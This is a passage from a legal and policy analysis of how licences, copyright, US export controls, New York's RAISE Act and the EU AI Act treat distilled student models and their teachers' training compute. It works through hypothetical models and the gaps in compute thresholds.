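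The law on a model's answers is clearer. Monash Lens cites *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, in which a US court held that copyright requires a human author. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that writing a prompt is generally not enough to make someone the author of the result. If a user did contribute enough to gain a copyright, it would normally belong to the user, not the model's owner. The cost of training does not create a right either, because the Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991) that hard work alone earns no copyright.

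Even an owner with copyright in the teacher's answers may not be able to enforce it against a student trained on them. Monash Lens argues that the student learns a way of working, which copyright does not protect. It compares this with *Lotus v. Borland*, where a court refused to protect a program's menu structure because it was a method of operation. The argument is weaker if the student repeats long passages of its teacher's text.

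If courts accept that copyright protects model weights, an owner might be able to enforce it against people who never agreed to the licence but hold a quantised copy or a fine-tune. It is very unlikely to help against those who hold a student model.

### One restriction through two generations

Suppose a company downloads Gemma 3 and accepts Google's terms, which forbid a particular use. The company then trains a student model on Gemma's answers so that it performs like Gemma. The student is a derivative under Google's definition, and the contract requires the company to pass the restriction on.

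If company B downloads a student of a Google model under company A's licence, B has a contract with A. B may also have one with Google, because Google's terms treat the use of a derivative as acceptance. If A ignores what B does, Google would have to prove that B accepted its terms, or show that A's licence was meant to benefit Google. OpenRAIL-M has the same weakness. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) notes that a distributor under OpenRAIL-M must make the restrictions enforceable but need not enforce them, and that the licence does not make clear who can. BigScience leaves enforcement to the developer who adopts the licence, and argues that the restrictions are a deterrent even if nobody enforces them.

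Next, B trains a second student on the answers of the first student, A's model. Google's definition of "Output" includes the answers of derivatives, but its definition of a derivative refers to the "Output of Gemma" and requires that the new model be meant to perform like Gemma. B may have wanted only to imitate A's model. Google could reply that the second student is still a work "based on Gemma", but the licence does not make clear whether it is.

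Finally, B publishes the second student under the MIT licence and company C downloads it. C has no agreement with Google or A, and the model contains none of Gemma's weights. Google might sue B, but it has no clear claim against C. If A and B had made fine-tunes instead of students, C would hold an altered copy of Gemma's weights, and Google could at least argue that C was infringing its copyright.

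The restriction can also be lost much earlier. A might wrongly publish the first student under the MIT licence, which would put B in C's position. Someone might also post a collection of Gemma's answers, which Google's terms do not treat as a derivative. A developer who finds the collection and trains on it has not accepted those terms. Duan complains that many datasets on Hugging Face do not name the model that generated them, so this developer might not know that Gemma was the teacher.

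A statute can bind C without C's agreement. A legislature could apply Google's definition of a derivative to everyone who holds such a model, but it would have to resolve the second-generation question, which Google's wording leaves open.

### The five models under T's terms

Assume that T's terms of service forbid using its answers to train a competing model.

| Model | Claim against the maker | Claim against a later user who accepted no terms |
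|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | Contract, if T's owner had licensed the weights to the maker; a thief has no contract | Copyright, if weights qualify |
| Fine-tune | Same as for the quantised copy | Copyright, if weights qualify |
| Heavy student | Contract, if the maker accepted the terms and the student competes with T | Probably none |
| Light student | Same as for the heavy student | Probably none |
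| Independent model | None | None |

The ban has no minimum, so the difference between 40% and 5% of the training operations does not affect whether the students' makers broke the terms. That difference could affect the damages, since T's owner would have to show its losses from the breach. If the light student's maker bought T's answers from a customer who had broken the terms, the owner's contract claim would normally be against the customer.

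### The case for and against output clauses

The commercial argument for these clauses is that a competitor can obtain part of the benefit of a developer's training for a small fraction of the cost. The safety argument is that if a licence forbids a harmful use but does not cover students, a user can escape the restriction by distilling the model.

Duan also fears for open research, because widespread distillation could make developers less willing to publish models such as Qwen and push them towards closed services whose terms forbid distillation. Recent releases do not support this so far. Duan notes that DeepSeek and Qwen have moved from custom licences to standard open source ones. Google and Meta have since released models on similar terms. These companies may simply be willing to give away their smaller models. Google still restricts training on the outputs of models it sells as a service.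 Meta's choice is more surprising because it trained Muse Glimmer on the outputs of its larger Muse Spark model, as Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports. Anyone may now train on Muse Glimmer's answers and so indirectly obtain some of Muse Spark's ability.

Sokhansanj argues against giving developers control over what others learn from their models. AI companies have benefited from open source software, published research, the public's writing and their users' data. He argues that if they could learn from everyone else but stop others from learning from them, AI would become more concentrated in the few companies with the most computing power and data. He mainly opposes a new property right in outputs, which would bind everyone. A contractual ban does less damage because it binds only customers, but when nearly every leading provider imposes one,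 a new competitor has few strong models to learn from lawfully.

Broad clauses can also hinder research. Read literally, Llama 2's ban on improving other language models covered using Llama 2 to label a smaller model's internal features, if the labels later helped to improve that model. It also covered fine-tuning a small model on Llama 2's text as a first test of an idea. A university that wanted to comply would have had to avoid such work, while less careful researchers could ignore the clause at little risk.

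Open source specialists object on principle too. Under the Open Source Definition, which open source licences have to meet, a licence must not restrict other software distributed alongside the licensed program. One participant in *Distillation and OSS Licensing* compares an output clause to a drawing program's licence that controls every picture made with the program. Another replies that the clause covers only a new model that depends on the old one, and only if the new model's maker accepted the condition. The reply is fair for a narrow definition with a purpose test, like Gemma's, but less fair for Llama's naming rule, which applies however little of the model's output the maker used.

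A use restriction in an output clause does little for safety, because the people most likely to misuse a student are also the most likely to ignore the licence. A duty to name the teacher, as in ModelGo's notice or Llama's naming rule, burdens an honest maker much less and records the student's lineage, which tests of the finished model often cannot reveal.

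## The 2025 US export rule that counted the teacher's compute

Unlike a licence, which binds the people who accept it, an export control applies by law to anyone who sends a listed item abroad. In January 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security adopted an export control on AI models, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It could cover a student model as well as its teacher, and its formula sometimes counted the computation used to train the teacher towards the student's total.

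The Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, never enforced the rule and formally repealed it in November 2026. The formula still matters because, unlike trade secret law and the open-weight licences, it set an exact minimum for inheritance.

### What entry 4E091 covered

The Bureau keeps a list of goods, software and technology that need a licence for export to some or all countries. The 2025 rule added entry 4E091, for the weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Sending these weights to another country, or passing them on within a foreign country, required a licence. An exception eased this requirement for many transfers involving companies from 19 low-risk places, including the United States.

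The Bureau of Industry and Security worried that advanced models could help non-experts build weapons and support cyberattacks, and that a thief could copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly. It considered weights valuable because training new ones may be much harder for a competitor than working out a model's architecture. Distillation weakens that reasoning, because a developer can train a useful student model with far less computation than its teacher needed.

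The entry did not cover open-weight models. The rule also put no new restrictions on using a model through an API or an app, because the Bureau wanted foreign customers to benefit from the best American models while the weights stayed in secure places. T's owner could therefore have sold T's answers to anyone it could already legally serve, including a company that planned to distil T.

The count included pre-training and all later training, but not collecting and selecting data. The total for a fine-tune of T therefore included T's 2×10^26 operations plus those used in the fine-tuning. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos found no known model above 10^26, so the Bureau was mostly writing rules for models that did not exist yet.

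### How the teacher's operations were added

A small student would have fallen far below 10^26 if the Bureau had counted only its own training. Technical Note 3 to the entry dealt with this in three steps:

1. Work out what share of the model's training operations involved unpublished data from a single other model. If the share is 10% or less, count only the model's own training.
2. If the share is more than 10%, add the operations that the other model used to generate the data.
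3. If the other model's weights are also unpublished, add the operations used to train it.

Export law treats information as published when the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it. The note treated different versions of a teacher, such as fine-tunes, as one model, so a student's maker could not get below 10% by splitting its queries among them.

The heavy student's maker spent 40% of the student's training operations on T's unpublished answers, so all three steps apply. Adding T's training operations to the student's own gives 2×10^26 + 3×10^24, or 2.03×10^26. The operations used to generate the answers raise the total slightly.

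The Bureau's own example of how to count operations allows a rough estimate of that extra amount. For each weight and each token, a model uses about two operations to process the token and another four to learn from it. If T has N_T weights, the student has N_S, and the student trains once on each of D tokens from T, then

$$\frac{\text{operations to generate the data}}{\text{operations to train on it}}\approx\frac{2N_TD}{6N_SD}=\frac{N_T}{3N_S}.$$

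Suppose T has ten times as many weights as the student. Generating the answers then took about 3.3 times as many operations as training on them. The heavy student's maker used 1.2×10^24 operations to train on T's answers, so generating them took about 4×10^24.

| Case | Student's own training | Generating the answers | Training T | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy student, T closed | 3×10^24 | 4×10^24 | 2×10^26 | 2.07×10^26 |
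| Heavy student, T open-weight | 3×10^24 | 4×10^24 | Not counted | 7×10^24 |
| Light student, T closed or open-weight | 3×10^24 | Not counted | Not counted | 3×10^24 |

With a closed teacher, the heavy student is over the threshold and the light student is at 3% of it. If T's owner had published T's weights, the heavy student would drop to 7% of the threshold, even though it had trained on the same text. T would need about 240 times as many weights as the student for the generation step alone to put the student over the threshold.

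A student that passed the 10% mark always had a higher count than its closed teacher, because the count included the teacher's training as well as its own. If the teacher was over the threshold, so was the student, however small. For a student like these, the count would also jump roughly 68-fold just past the 10% mark, from 3×10^24 operations at exactly 10% to more than 2×10^26.

This makes the count a poor measure of what a student model learned, as the findings of Busbridge and colleagues would also suggest. The formula makes more sense as a way to prevent evasion, because without it a company could have distilled a restricted model into a smaller one and exported the smaller model freely.

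#### Students of students

The note also covered chains of models. In its example, model A is used to train B and C, which are both used to train D, and A's training compute counts towards D only once. Suppose a third company spends 10^24 operations on a new model, 20% of them on the heavy student's unpublished answers. If the heavy student's weights are closed, the new model's total includes the training compute of both the heavy student and T, which brings it to at least 2.04×10^26 operations.

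Google's older Gemma terms leave it unclear whether a second-generation student is still a derivative. The export rule was clearer, but anyone in the chain could stop earlier training compute from counting towards later models by publishing their own model's weights. If the heavy student's maker had published that student's weights, the third company would have had to add only the operations used to generate the answers.

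### Exclusions for models close to published ones

The entry covered a model derived from an open-weight model only if its maker had trained it further with more than 2.5×10^25 operations or 25% of the training operations, whichever was higher. The text did not make clear whether the 25% referred to the original training or to the total after the new training. For an open-weight model trained with 2×10^26 operations, the limit would be 5×10^25 on the first reading and about 6.7×10^25 on the second.

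This exclusion could have exempted the heavy student from the rule. Its maker might have started from an open-weight model, as DeepSeek did with all six R1 students, and added only 3×10^24 operations of its own, far below the limit. The maker could then argue that the exclusion applied, while the Bureau could reply that the added training should include T's operations under Technical Note 3. The text did not settle this. If the maker was right, the rule did not cover the most common way to make a student.

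Starting from an open-weight model could also have kept the student below the 10% mark, because the count included pre-training and so the base model's operations increased the total. If the base model had taken 10^25 operations, the heavy student's 1.2×10^24 operations on T's answers would be 9.2% of the total, and none of T's compute would count.

Another exclusion raised the threshold as open-weight models improved. The Bureau would identify the most capable open-weight model using a combination of widely used benchmarks, then estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. A closed model trained with fewer operations than that needed no licence. To give exporters some certainty, the Bureau could not lower the figure when training methods became more efficient.

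If the figure had reached 3×10^26, the entry would have covered neither T nor the heavy student. The reasoning is that restricting a closed model achieves little if anyone can download an equally good one. But the exclusion compared numbers of operations, not the closed model's own scores. A company might therefore still have needed a licence for a weak model it had trained wastefully, but not for a stronger one it had trained with unusually efficient private methods.

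Exporters could apply this exclusion themselves by relying on any guidance from the Bureau or any technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department. If there were none, they could ask the Bureau to classify the model.

If all five example models are closed and no open-weight model has raised the threshold, the results are as follows.

| Model | Operations counted | Covered by 4E091? |
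|---|---|---|
| Quantised copy | 2×10^26 | Yes |
| Fine-tune | 2×10^26 plus the new training | Yes |
| Heavy student | About 2.07×10^26 | Yes, but doubtful if its maker started from an open-weight model |
| Light student | 3×10^24 | No |
| Independent model | Its own training only | Only if that reached 10^26 |

The independent model matches T's benchmark scores, but its maker could have exported the weights without a licence if training had taken only 8×10^25 operations. Under entry 4E091, a model's treatment depended mainly on its lineage and training compute, so two equally dangerous models could be treated differently.

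### Ways around the count

A maker could avoid the formula by training on a large collection of T's answers that someone had already posted publicly online. Those answers would not count towards the 10%, and the note made no exception for answers posted in breach of T's terms. There was a good reason to exempt published text, since developers pick it up from the web without meaning to, but the exemption would also have covered deliberate distillation.

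A maker could also have trained a small student on data from several closed teachers and stayed below the threshold. If several closed models had generated the data for more than 10% of the training, the note added only the training operations of the model that had used the most. Three closed teachers trained with 6×10^25 operations each would therefore have added 6×10^25 to the student's total, not 1.8×10^26.

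The wording also left room to argue about whether several teachers had to pass the 10% mark together or separately. If a student spent 8% of its training on output from each of five closed models, their combined share would be 40%, but none would pass 10% alone. The sentence on multiple models seems aimed at the combined share, since otherwise it would do little to stop a maker from splitting its queries among rival companies.

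Diluting the teacher's answers would have been more expensive. To cut T's share from 40% to 10% without using fewer of its answers, the heavy student's maker would have had to do four times as much total training, raising the cost from $6 million to $24 million at the same price per operation. Some makers would not have needed to dilute anything, since R1's text made up less than 0.1% of its students' training.

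It was also unclear whether the formula covered reinforcement learning in which the teacher model, T, only marks the student's attempts. The Bureau could have argued that the marks were data generated by T, but the note did not mention this kind of feedback.

Even an honest maker of a student model could have had trouble with the calculation, because the owner of a closed model often keeps the number of training operations secret. Outsiders can estimate T's count, but if it was close to 10^26, the error could easily be large enough to matter. The Bureau would have needed the maker's training records to check T's share of the data.

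T's owner would have had the best records. If it distilled T into a small closed model for its own customers, it would know how much of the small model's training data came from T and how much compute T's training used. It would also have needed a licence or an exception to store the small model on servers abroad. The rule would therefore have been easiest to enforce against American companies that distilled their own models and hardest against foreign companies that distilled someone else's.

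### Distillation as a loophole in compute thresholds

Pistillo and Villalobos described the problem before the Bureau published its formula. Governments use the number of operations used in training as a rough measure of a model's abilities because more training usually produces a better model. Distillation weakens that relationship because a developer can reuse an existing model to reach the same ability with fewer operations, and so avoid obligations that would have applied to a model trained from scratch.

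The 2023 executive order left unclear whether a teacher's training compute counted towards its student's total when the teacher was below the reporting threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos recommended that regulators allow for distillation reducing the training compute a model needs by a factor of up to about ten. A regulator could then treat a student trained with 10^25 operations as if it had been trained with 10^26.

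Multiplying the heavy student's 3×10^24 operations by ten would give 3×10^25, which is still below the threshold, whereas the Bureau's formula, which adds the teacher's training, gave more than 2×10^26. The multiplier comes closer to measuring how much computation the student's maker saved. It also doesn't require knowing how many operations went into training the teacher, and it could apply to students of open-weight models. But a single multiplier would be the same for both example students, even though one used eight times as much of T's output as the other. Pistillo and Villalobos also acknowledged that estimates of such savings come from experiments that were not designed to measure them.

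Their advice on fine-tuning was stricter than the Bureau's exclusion for derived models. They found that fine-tuning began to produce a statistically significant improvement in a model's general performance, about 2%, once it used 14.4% as much compute as the original training, so they proposed counting fine-tuning compute above 15%. For an open-weight model trained with 10^26 operations, that threshold would be 1.5×10^25 operations, while the Bureau allowed at least 2.5×10^25.

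Entry 4E091 also left out the computation a model uses when it answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times more of this computation than is most efficient can usually make up for about 100 times less training. The owner of a small student could therefore recover some of the teacher's advantage by letting the student reason for longer, without any more training.

### Older rules for foreign-made goods

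US export law already had two ways to extend American restrictions to products made abroad. Under one, the de minimis rule, a foreign-made machine generally comes under US control if restricted American parts make up more than 25% of its value, or more than 10% if it is going to one of a few heavily sanctioned countries. A $1,000 machine with $200 of such parts could go to most countries without a US licence, but not to Iran. For some sensitive items, any amount of restricted American parts brings the product under US control.

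Whether the foreign direct product rules cover a product depends on how it was made. A chip from a factory in Asia can come under US control because the factory used American technology or equipment, even if the chip contains nothing from the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security has extended this approach several times, and in December 2024 it added rules for goods that help certain countries make advanced chips.

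The de minimis rule fits the fine-tune naturally, because the fine-tune contains an altered version of T's weights, although it would be hard to say what share of the fine-tune's value they represent. The rule does not suit the two students, which contain no part of T. They are more like chips from a factory with American machines, because T helped to produce them. Technical Note 3 combined the two ideas by applying a minimum share, as in the de minimis rule, to something used in production.

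According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the 2025 rule created a new foreign direct product rule for certain model weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with US technology or equipment. On that description, a foreign student model could come under US law because of the chips used to train it, not because of its teacher. If a foreign company had trained the heavy student on chips outside US jurisdiction, the rule would not have covered it, even though 40% of the training used an American model's answers.

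There may be fewer such chips than it seems. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists guidance from May 2025 on how a US ban on dealing in illegally exported or produced items applies to China's own advanced chips. But jurisdiction alone would have achieved little, because the licence requirement applied when someone exported weights or transferred them to someone else. It would not have stopped a foreign company from using a student model on the same computers where the company had trained it.

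### From non-enforcement to repeal

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and planned to repeal it. The rule legally remained in place, because an agency normally has to publish a new rule to remove an old one, and the Department had not done so. Many people nonetheless took the announcement as the end of the rule.

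Entry 4E091 therefore stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the promise not to enforce was itself a rule that the Department should have submitted to Congress. It also concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies to keep checking whether the AI Diffusion Rule covered their exports of weights, since the government has five years to bring a case.

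The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule removed entry 4E091. Removing the entry also removed the formula for counting a teacher's operations.

In December 2026, the sender of T's weights no longer has to check them against that entry. More general export rules can still apply to closed weights, for example if the sender knows that they will help someone build weapons of mass destruction or will go to a blacklisted company. These rules depend on who will use the weights and for what, and do not count the compute used to train a teacher.

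### The November 2026 rule on overseas computing

The rule that repealed 4E091 restricts access to computing power instead. Chinese companies that cannot import advanced American chips have been able to rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* pointed out in 2025 that no US export control would apply to renting out computing power once the AI Diffusion Rule was gone. Someone who had lawfully obtained the chips could use them to help a customer develop AI in China.

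Under the new rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence, and those already serving them have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts recommendation systems of the kind online shops and social media companies use.

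The rule keeps the older ways in which a product inherits controls from the technology or parts used to make it. According to Morrison Foerster, the Bureau kept the worldwide scope of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and allowed no de minimis level for the new data centre control. A company therefore cannot escape the control by building American chips into a foreign-made server.

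The limit is a combined "total processing performance" of 12 million, a measure that reflects a chip's speed and the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. At 40% of their maximum 16-bit speed, these chips would perform about 3×10^17 operations per second and need about 21 years to train T, but less than four months to train the heavy student. A foreign company could therefore train a student like this without exceeding the limit, but could not train its own version of T in a reasonable time.

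The rule may still slow distillation at the largest Chinese companies, whose student models are much bigger. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot. One of them said Z.ai's next flagship model, which has roughly 3 trillion weights, was late partly because of better defences against distillation, and that the new computing restrictions could delay it until 2027. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

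These accounts are anonymous, and the companies may have other reasons for delays. But if the account of Z.ai is right, American models' output contributed enough to its new model that losing some of it disrupted the schedule. This disruption would be better evidence of distillation's value than a count of queries. It would also suggest that access to the teacher and access to chips can both matter, whereas the November rule restricts only the chips.

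### China's proposal to separate models from services

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries published draft export controls covering 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and agents, with comments open until 15 November. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews, describes an explanation of the draft by a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. Under that explanation, the controls would cover transferring a model abroad or installing it on servers there, but not serving foreign users through an API, a website or an app, even if the model itself was on the list.

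The American rule of 2025 made much the same distinction. Both governments focused on where the weights go and left customers free to buy answers, which leaves both approaches weak against distillation. If T belonged to a Chinese company, the draft would restrict sending the quantised copy abroad, but a foreign customer could still query T through its API and train the heavy student in another country without T's weights crossing a border.

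The US entry 4E091 did not apply to open-weight models, whereas the Chinese draft offers automatic licences for open-source releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them for use overseas, according to the same state-affiliated account. An automatic licence would probably not stop such a release, but it could give the Chinese government a record of which models had left the country. That record would not show who trained student models on the weights once they were public.

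## Safety laws: New York's deleted distillation clause and Europe's thresholds

Safety laws for the largest AI models mostly require developers to assess dangers, publish what they find and report serious incidents. Such a law can extend a teacher model's duties to its student, so that the student's maker must assess it too, or extend the teacher's clearance, so that the maker can skip part of the assessment because the teacher has already passed. Wrongly extending a clearance is the more serious error, because a dangerous model may reach the public untested, while wrongly extending a duty only causes some unnecessary testing.

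New York enacted a law that treated some distilled models like their teacher models, then deleted that provision three months later. A European Union code of practice sometimes allows one model's assessment to be used for another.

### New York's original clause

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025. The text she signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a "frontier model" in two ways. The first definition covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second covered a model "produced by applying knowledge distillation" to a model that met the first definition, if the new model's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

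The act defined knowledge distillation as "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". A student therefore had to meet both a lineage test, by coming from a frontier model, and a similarity test, by resembling that model in ability. The act set no minimum share of training data, so the light student could qualify as easily as the heavy one. Each cost $6 million to train, just above the floor.

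Much would have depended on how a court read the definition:

- The act did not say which benchmarks or margin made capabilities "similar". DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student came within about 7 points of R1 on AIME, which one judge might call similar and another might not.
- "Smaller" excluded a student as large as its teacher. The act also did not say whether to measure size by total weights or by the weights a model uses for each token.
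- "Supervised learning" describes fine-tuning on a teacher's answers. It does not naturally describe reinforcement learning in which the teacher only marks the student's attempts.
- The teacher itself had to have used more than 10^26 operations, so a student of the heavy student would have escaped.

The cost floor would have excluded the cheapest method of distillation. DeepSeek's fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B took roughly 2.5×10^21 operations, assuming three passes over the text R1 generated. That would cost about $5,000, a thousandth of the floor, at the heavy student's price per operation. The act counted only the cost of a model's "final training run" and did not specify whether that included another company's pre-training of the base model.

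The cost floor was a late addition. The bill that the New York State Senate first printed in March 2025 covered every model distilled from a frontier model, whatever it cost. A commenter on Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025), a close reading of the bill, explained that without a floor, a hedge fund that had spent heavily on specialised models might come under the law because an intern spent a few hundred dollars distilling a frontier model.

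### Who would have had to comply

Even if a student counted as a frontier model, its maker had duties only if it was a "large developer", a company that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The heavy student's maker had spent $6 million and would have needed 17 such students to pass that threshold. The clause would therefore have applied mainly to companies that already trained frontier models and then distilled them. An outsider that distilled T once would have had no duties.

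Google, for example, distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, as Toner (2026) noted in testimony to a US Senate committee. Under the original act, a large developer that released such a distilled model would have had to write and publish a safety protocol for it, keep detailed test records and put safeguards in place. It could not have released the model if the release created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which the act defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes.

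In June 2025 the clause probably covered no existing model. Mowshowitz thought xAI's Grok 3 was likely the only model above 10^26 operations. He asked OpenAI's o3-pro how many distilled models would qualify. Its estimate was zero, with Anthropic's Claude Haiku as a possible exception, and its answer included a forecast that the number would grow, mostly through companies already training frontier models.

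The original act also gave the teacher's owner two duties relevant to distillation. The owner's safety protocol had to describe how the owner tested whether others could use the model "to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. Because some students were frontier models, the owner would have had to consider what a distiller could make from the teacher. The owner also had to report "unauthorized use" of a frontier model within 72 hours if the incident demonstrated an increased risk of critical harm. Distillation through thousands of false accounts might have been such an incident.

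These duties may have done more for safety than the definition of a student model. T's owner can see the queries and limit them, whereas New York could struggle to find the maker of a foreign student model, let alone fine it.

### Why the clause disappeared

No public document seems to explain why New York dropped distilled models. Hochul objected in her approval memorandum that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The undefined phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities" fits that complaint, but the quoted passage does not mention it. The amendment that removed the clause, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), does not mention distillation in its legislative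 findings either.

The clause most likely disappeared when the governor replaced the whole text. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she opened negotiations with a proposal that copied California's SB 53 almost word for word. Legislators then bargained to restore parts of their own bill, such as the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. California's law had no distillation clause, and the sponsors evidently did not get theirs restored. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) confirms that the final definition excludes distilled models.

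Deleting the distillation clause was a bigger change than the lack of debate might suggest. When Assemblyman Alex Bores introduced the bill, *NY State Has a New Frontier Model Bill*, a short post by a supporter, called the coverage of distilled models the bill's biggest difference from earlier bills in the style of California's SB 1047.

Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The original act was to take effect on 19 March, the ninetieth day after it became law, so the clause may formally have been in force for eight days. The amendment moved the start date to 1 January 2027, so as of December 2026 the revised law does not yet bind anyone.

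### The definition New York took from California

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York copied its definition of a frontier model almost exactly, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes. Both laws cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

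This test depends on whether a model's weights derive from an earlier model's. A fine-tune of T qualifies immediately because its count includes T's 2×10^26 operations. The maker of a student trained from random weights modified no earlier model, so the student's count is only 3×10^24. If the maker had started from an open-weight model, that model's training would count, but T's still would not.

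A regulator could argue for a wider reading, because New York's count "shall include" the listed kinds of computing, which need not exclude others. The regulator might try to add the operations used to generate T's answers, or even those used to train T. Including the operations for generating answers would bring the heavy student's total only to about 7×10^24 if T has ten times as many weights, which is not enough. Adding T's own training would be enough, but New York's legislature removed an express distillation clause. A court would probably infer that the legislature meant to leave students out, much as *Festo* holds patent owners to the claims they narrowed.

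New York's definition of a "frontier developer" creates another gap. It covers someone who trained a frontier model "with respect to which the person has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of computing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) gives a similar definition for California. On a natural reading, an outsider who spends 10^24 operations fine-tuning T produces a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer, because T's owner used the other 2×10^26. Cooley more cautiously advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

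The amendment also changed which developers have the heaviest duties. The original act based them on what a company spent on training, whereas the amended act applies them to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates. City & State points out that the spending test would have covered companies in countries such as China, where developers tend to have lower revenue. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about new models and report critical safety incidents.

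Unauthorised distillation would seldom count as such an incident. The amended law covers unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, and distillation through an API doesn't involve access to the weights. The amended law also drops the duty to test whether others could use T to create another frontier model.

#### Distilled versions from the same company

The amended law might still cover a student that T's owner makes itself, because a frontier developer must publish a report on any "substantially modified version" of a frontier model before releasing it. Large developers must explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial. T's owner could treat a distilled version of T as a modified T, especially if it sold both under the same name. It could also call the student a separate model that used only 3×10^24 operations, and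 the text better supports that argument.

New York's new oversight office can write rules to implement the law and, from 2028, recommend changes to it in an annual report. The office could ask developers for more information about their distilled models. But a rule that extended the definition of a frontier model to include them would invite the objection that the legislature had rejected that extension.

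Other American proposals mostly follow California. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that a draft federal bill largely adopts the state definitions of a frontier model. Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require a Commerce Department official to define "substantial modification" within 180 days, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). The official could also raise the compute threshold, but that would not help cover small student models.

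LawAI, a legal research institute, had warned California's policy working group that fixed thresholds go out of date, and gave distillation as one reason why models below a threshold may deserve to be covered. Regular updates would help if students became generally dangerous at some lower amount of computing. But a threshold low enough to cover the heavy student, at 3×10^24, would also cover every other model trained with that much computing, including many much less capable ones.

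### Europe's one-third test

The European Union's AI Act sets much lower thresholds for training computation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The model's maker, or "provider", must document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure it against theft.

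The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, though they do not bind providers or courts. It gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect.

Training each student took thirty times the 10^23 compute threshold. If the makers trained the students from random weights and released them in Europe, the makers would normally have the basic duties even if the students inherited nothing from T. Inheritance would matter only for the heavier, systemic-risk duties.

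A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. For T, that means about 6.7×10^25 operations, which would cost about $133 million at the students' price. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says most fine-tuning will therefore not make a developer a provider.

If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives the threshold as 10^25, so a third is about 3.3×10^24. T's owner could make the test twenty times stricter for outsiders by keeping T's training compute secret.

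The new provider of an ordinary general-purpose model has to document only its own changes and data. But the new provider of a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. Under the law, the modified model counts as risky because the original did, but the original's assessment doesn't automatically carry over.

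Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals long before it uses a third of the original compute. Someone could remove much of T's safety training for a tiny fraction of $133 million without becoming its provider. The threshold protects small companies from paperwork, but it is a poor measure of whether a model needs a new safety test.

The test also compares a student with its base model, not its teacher. If the heavy student's maker had started from an open-weight model and used 3×10^24 operations, it would have counted as a provider only if training the base model had taken less than 9×10^24. Under the test, DeepSeek would not have counted as the provider of its R1 students, however much ability they gained from R1's text, because the fine-tuning used so little computation.

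The one-third test does not apply to a company's changes to its own model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the final guidelines treat the original provider's later development as part of the same model's lifecycle. This clearly covers fine-tuning or quantising of T by its owner. A student that the owner trains from random weights fits less well, because it has its own large training run and none of T's weights. It is better read as a new model, which the owner has to classify separately.

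### How synthetic data counts

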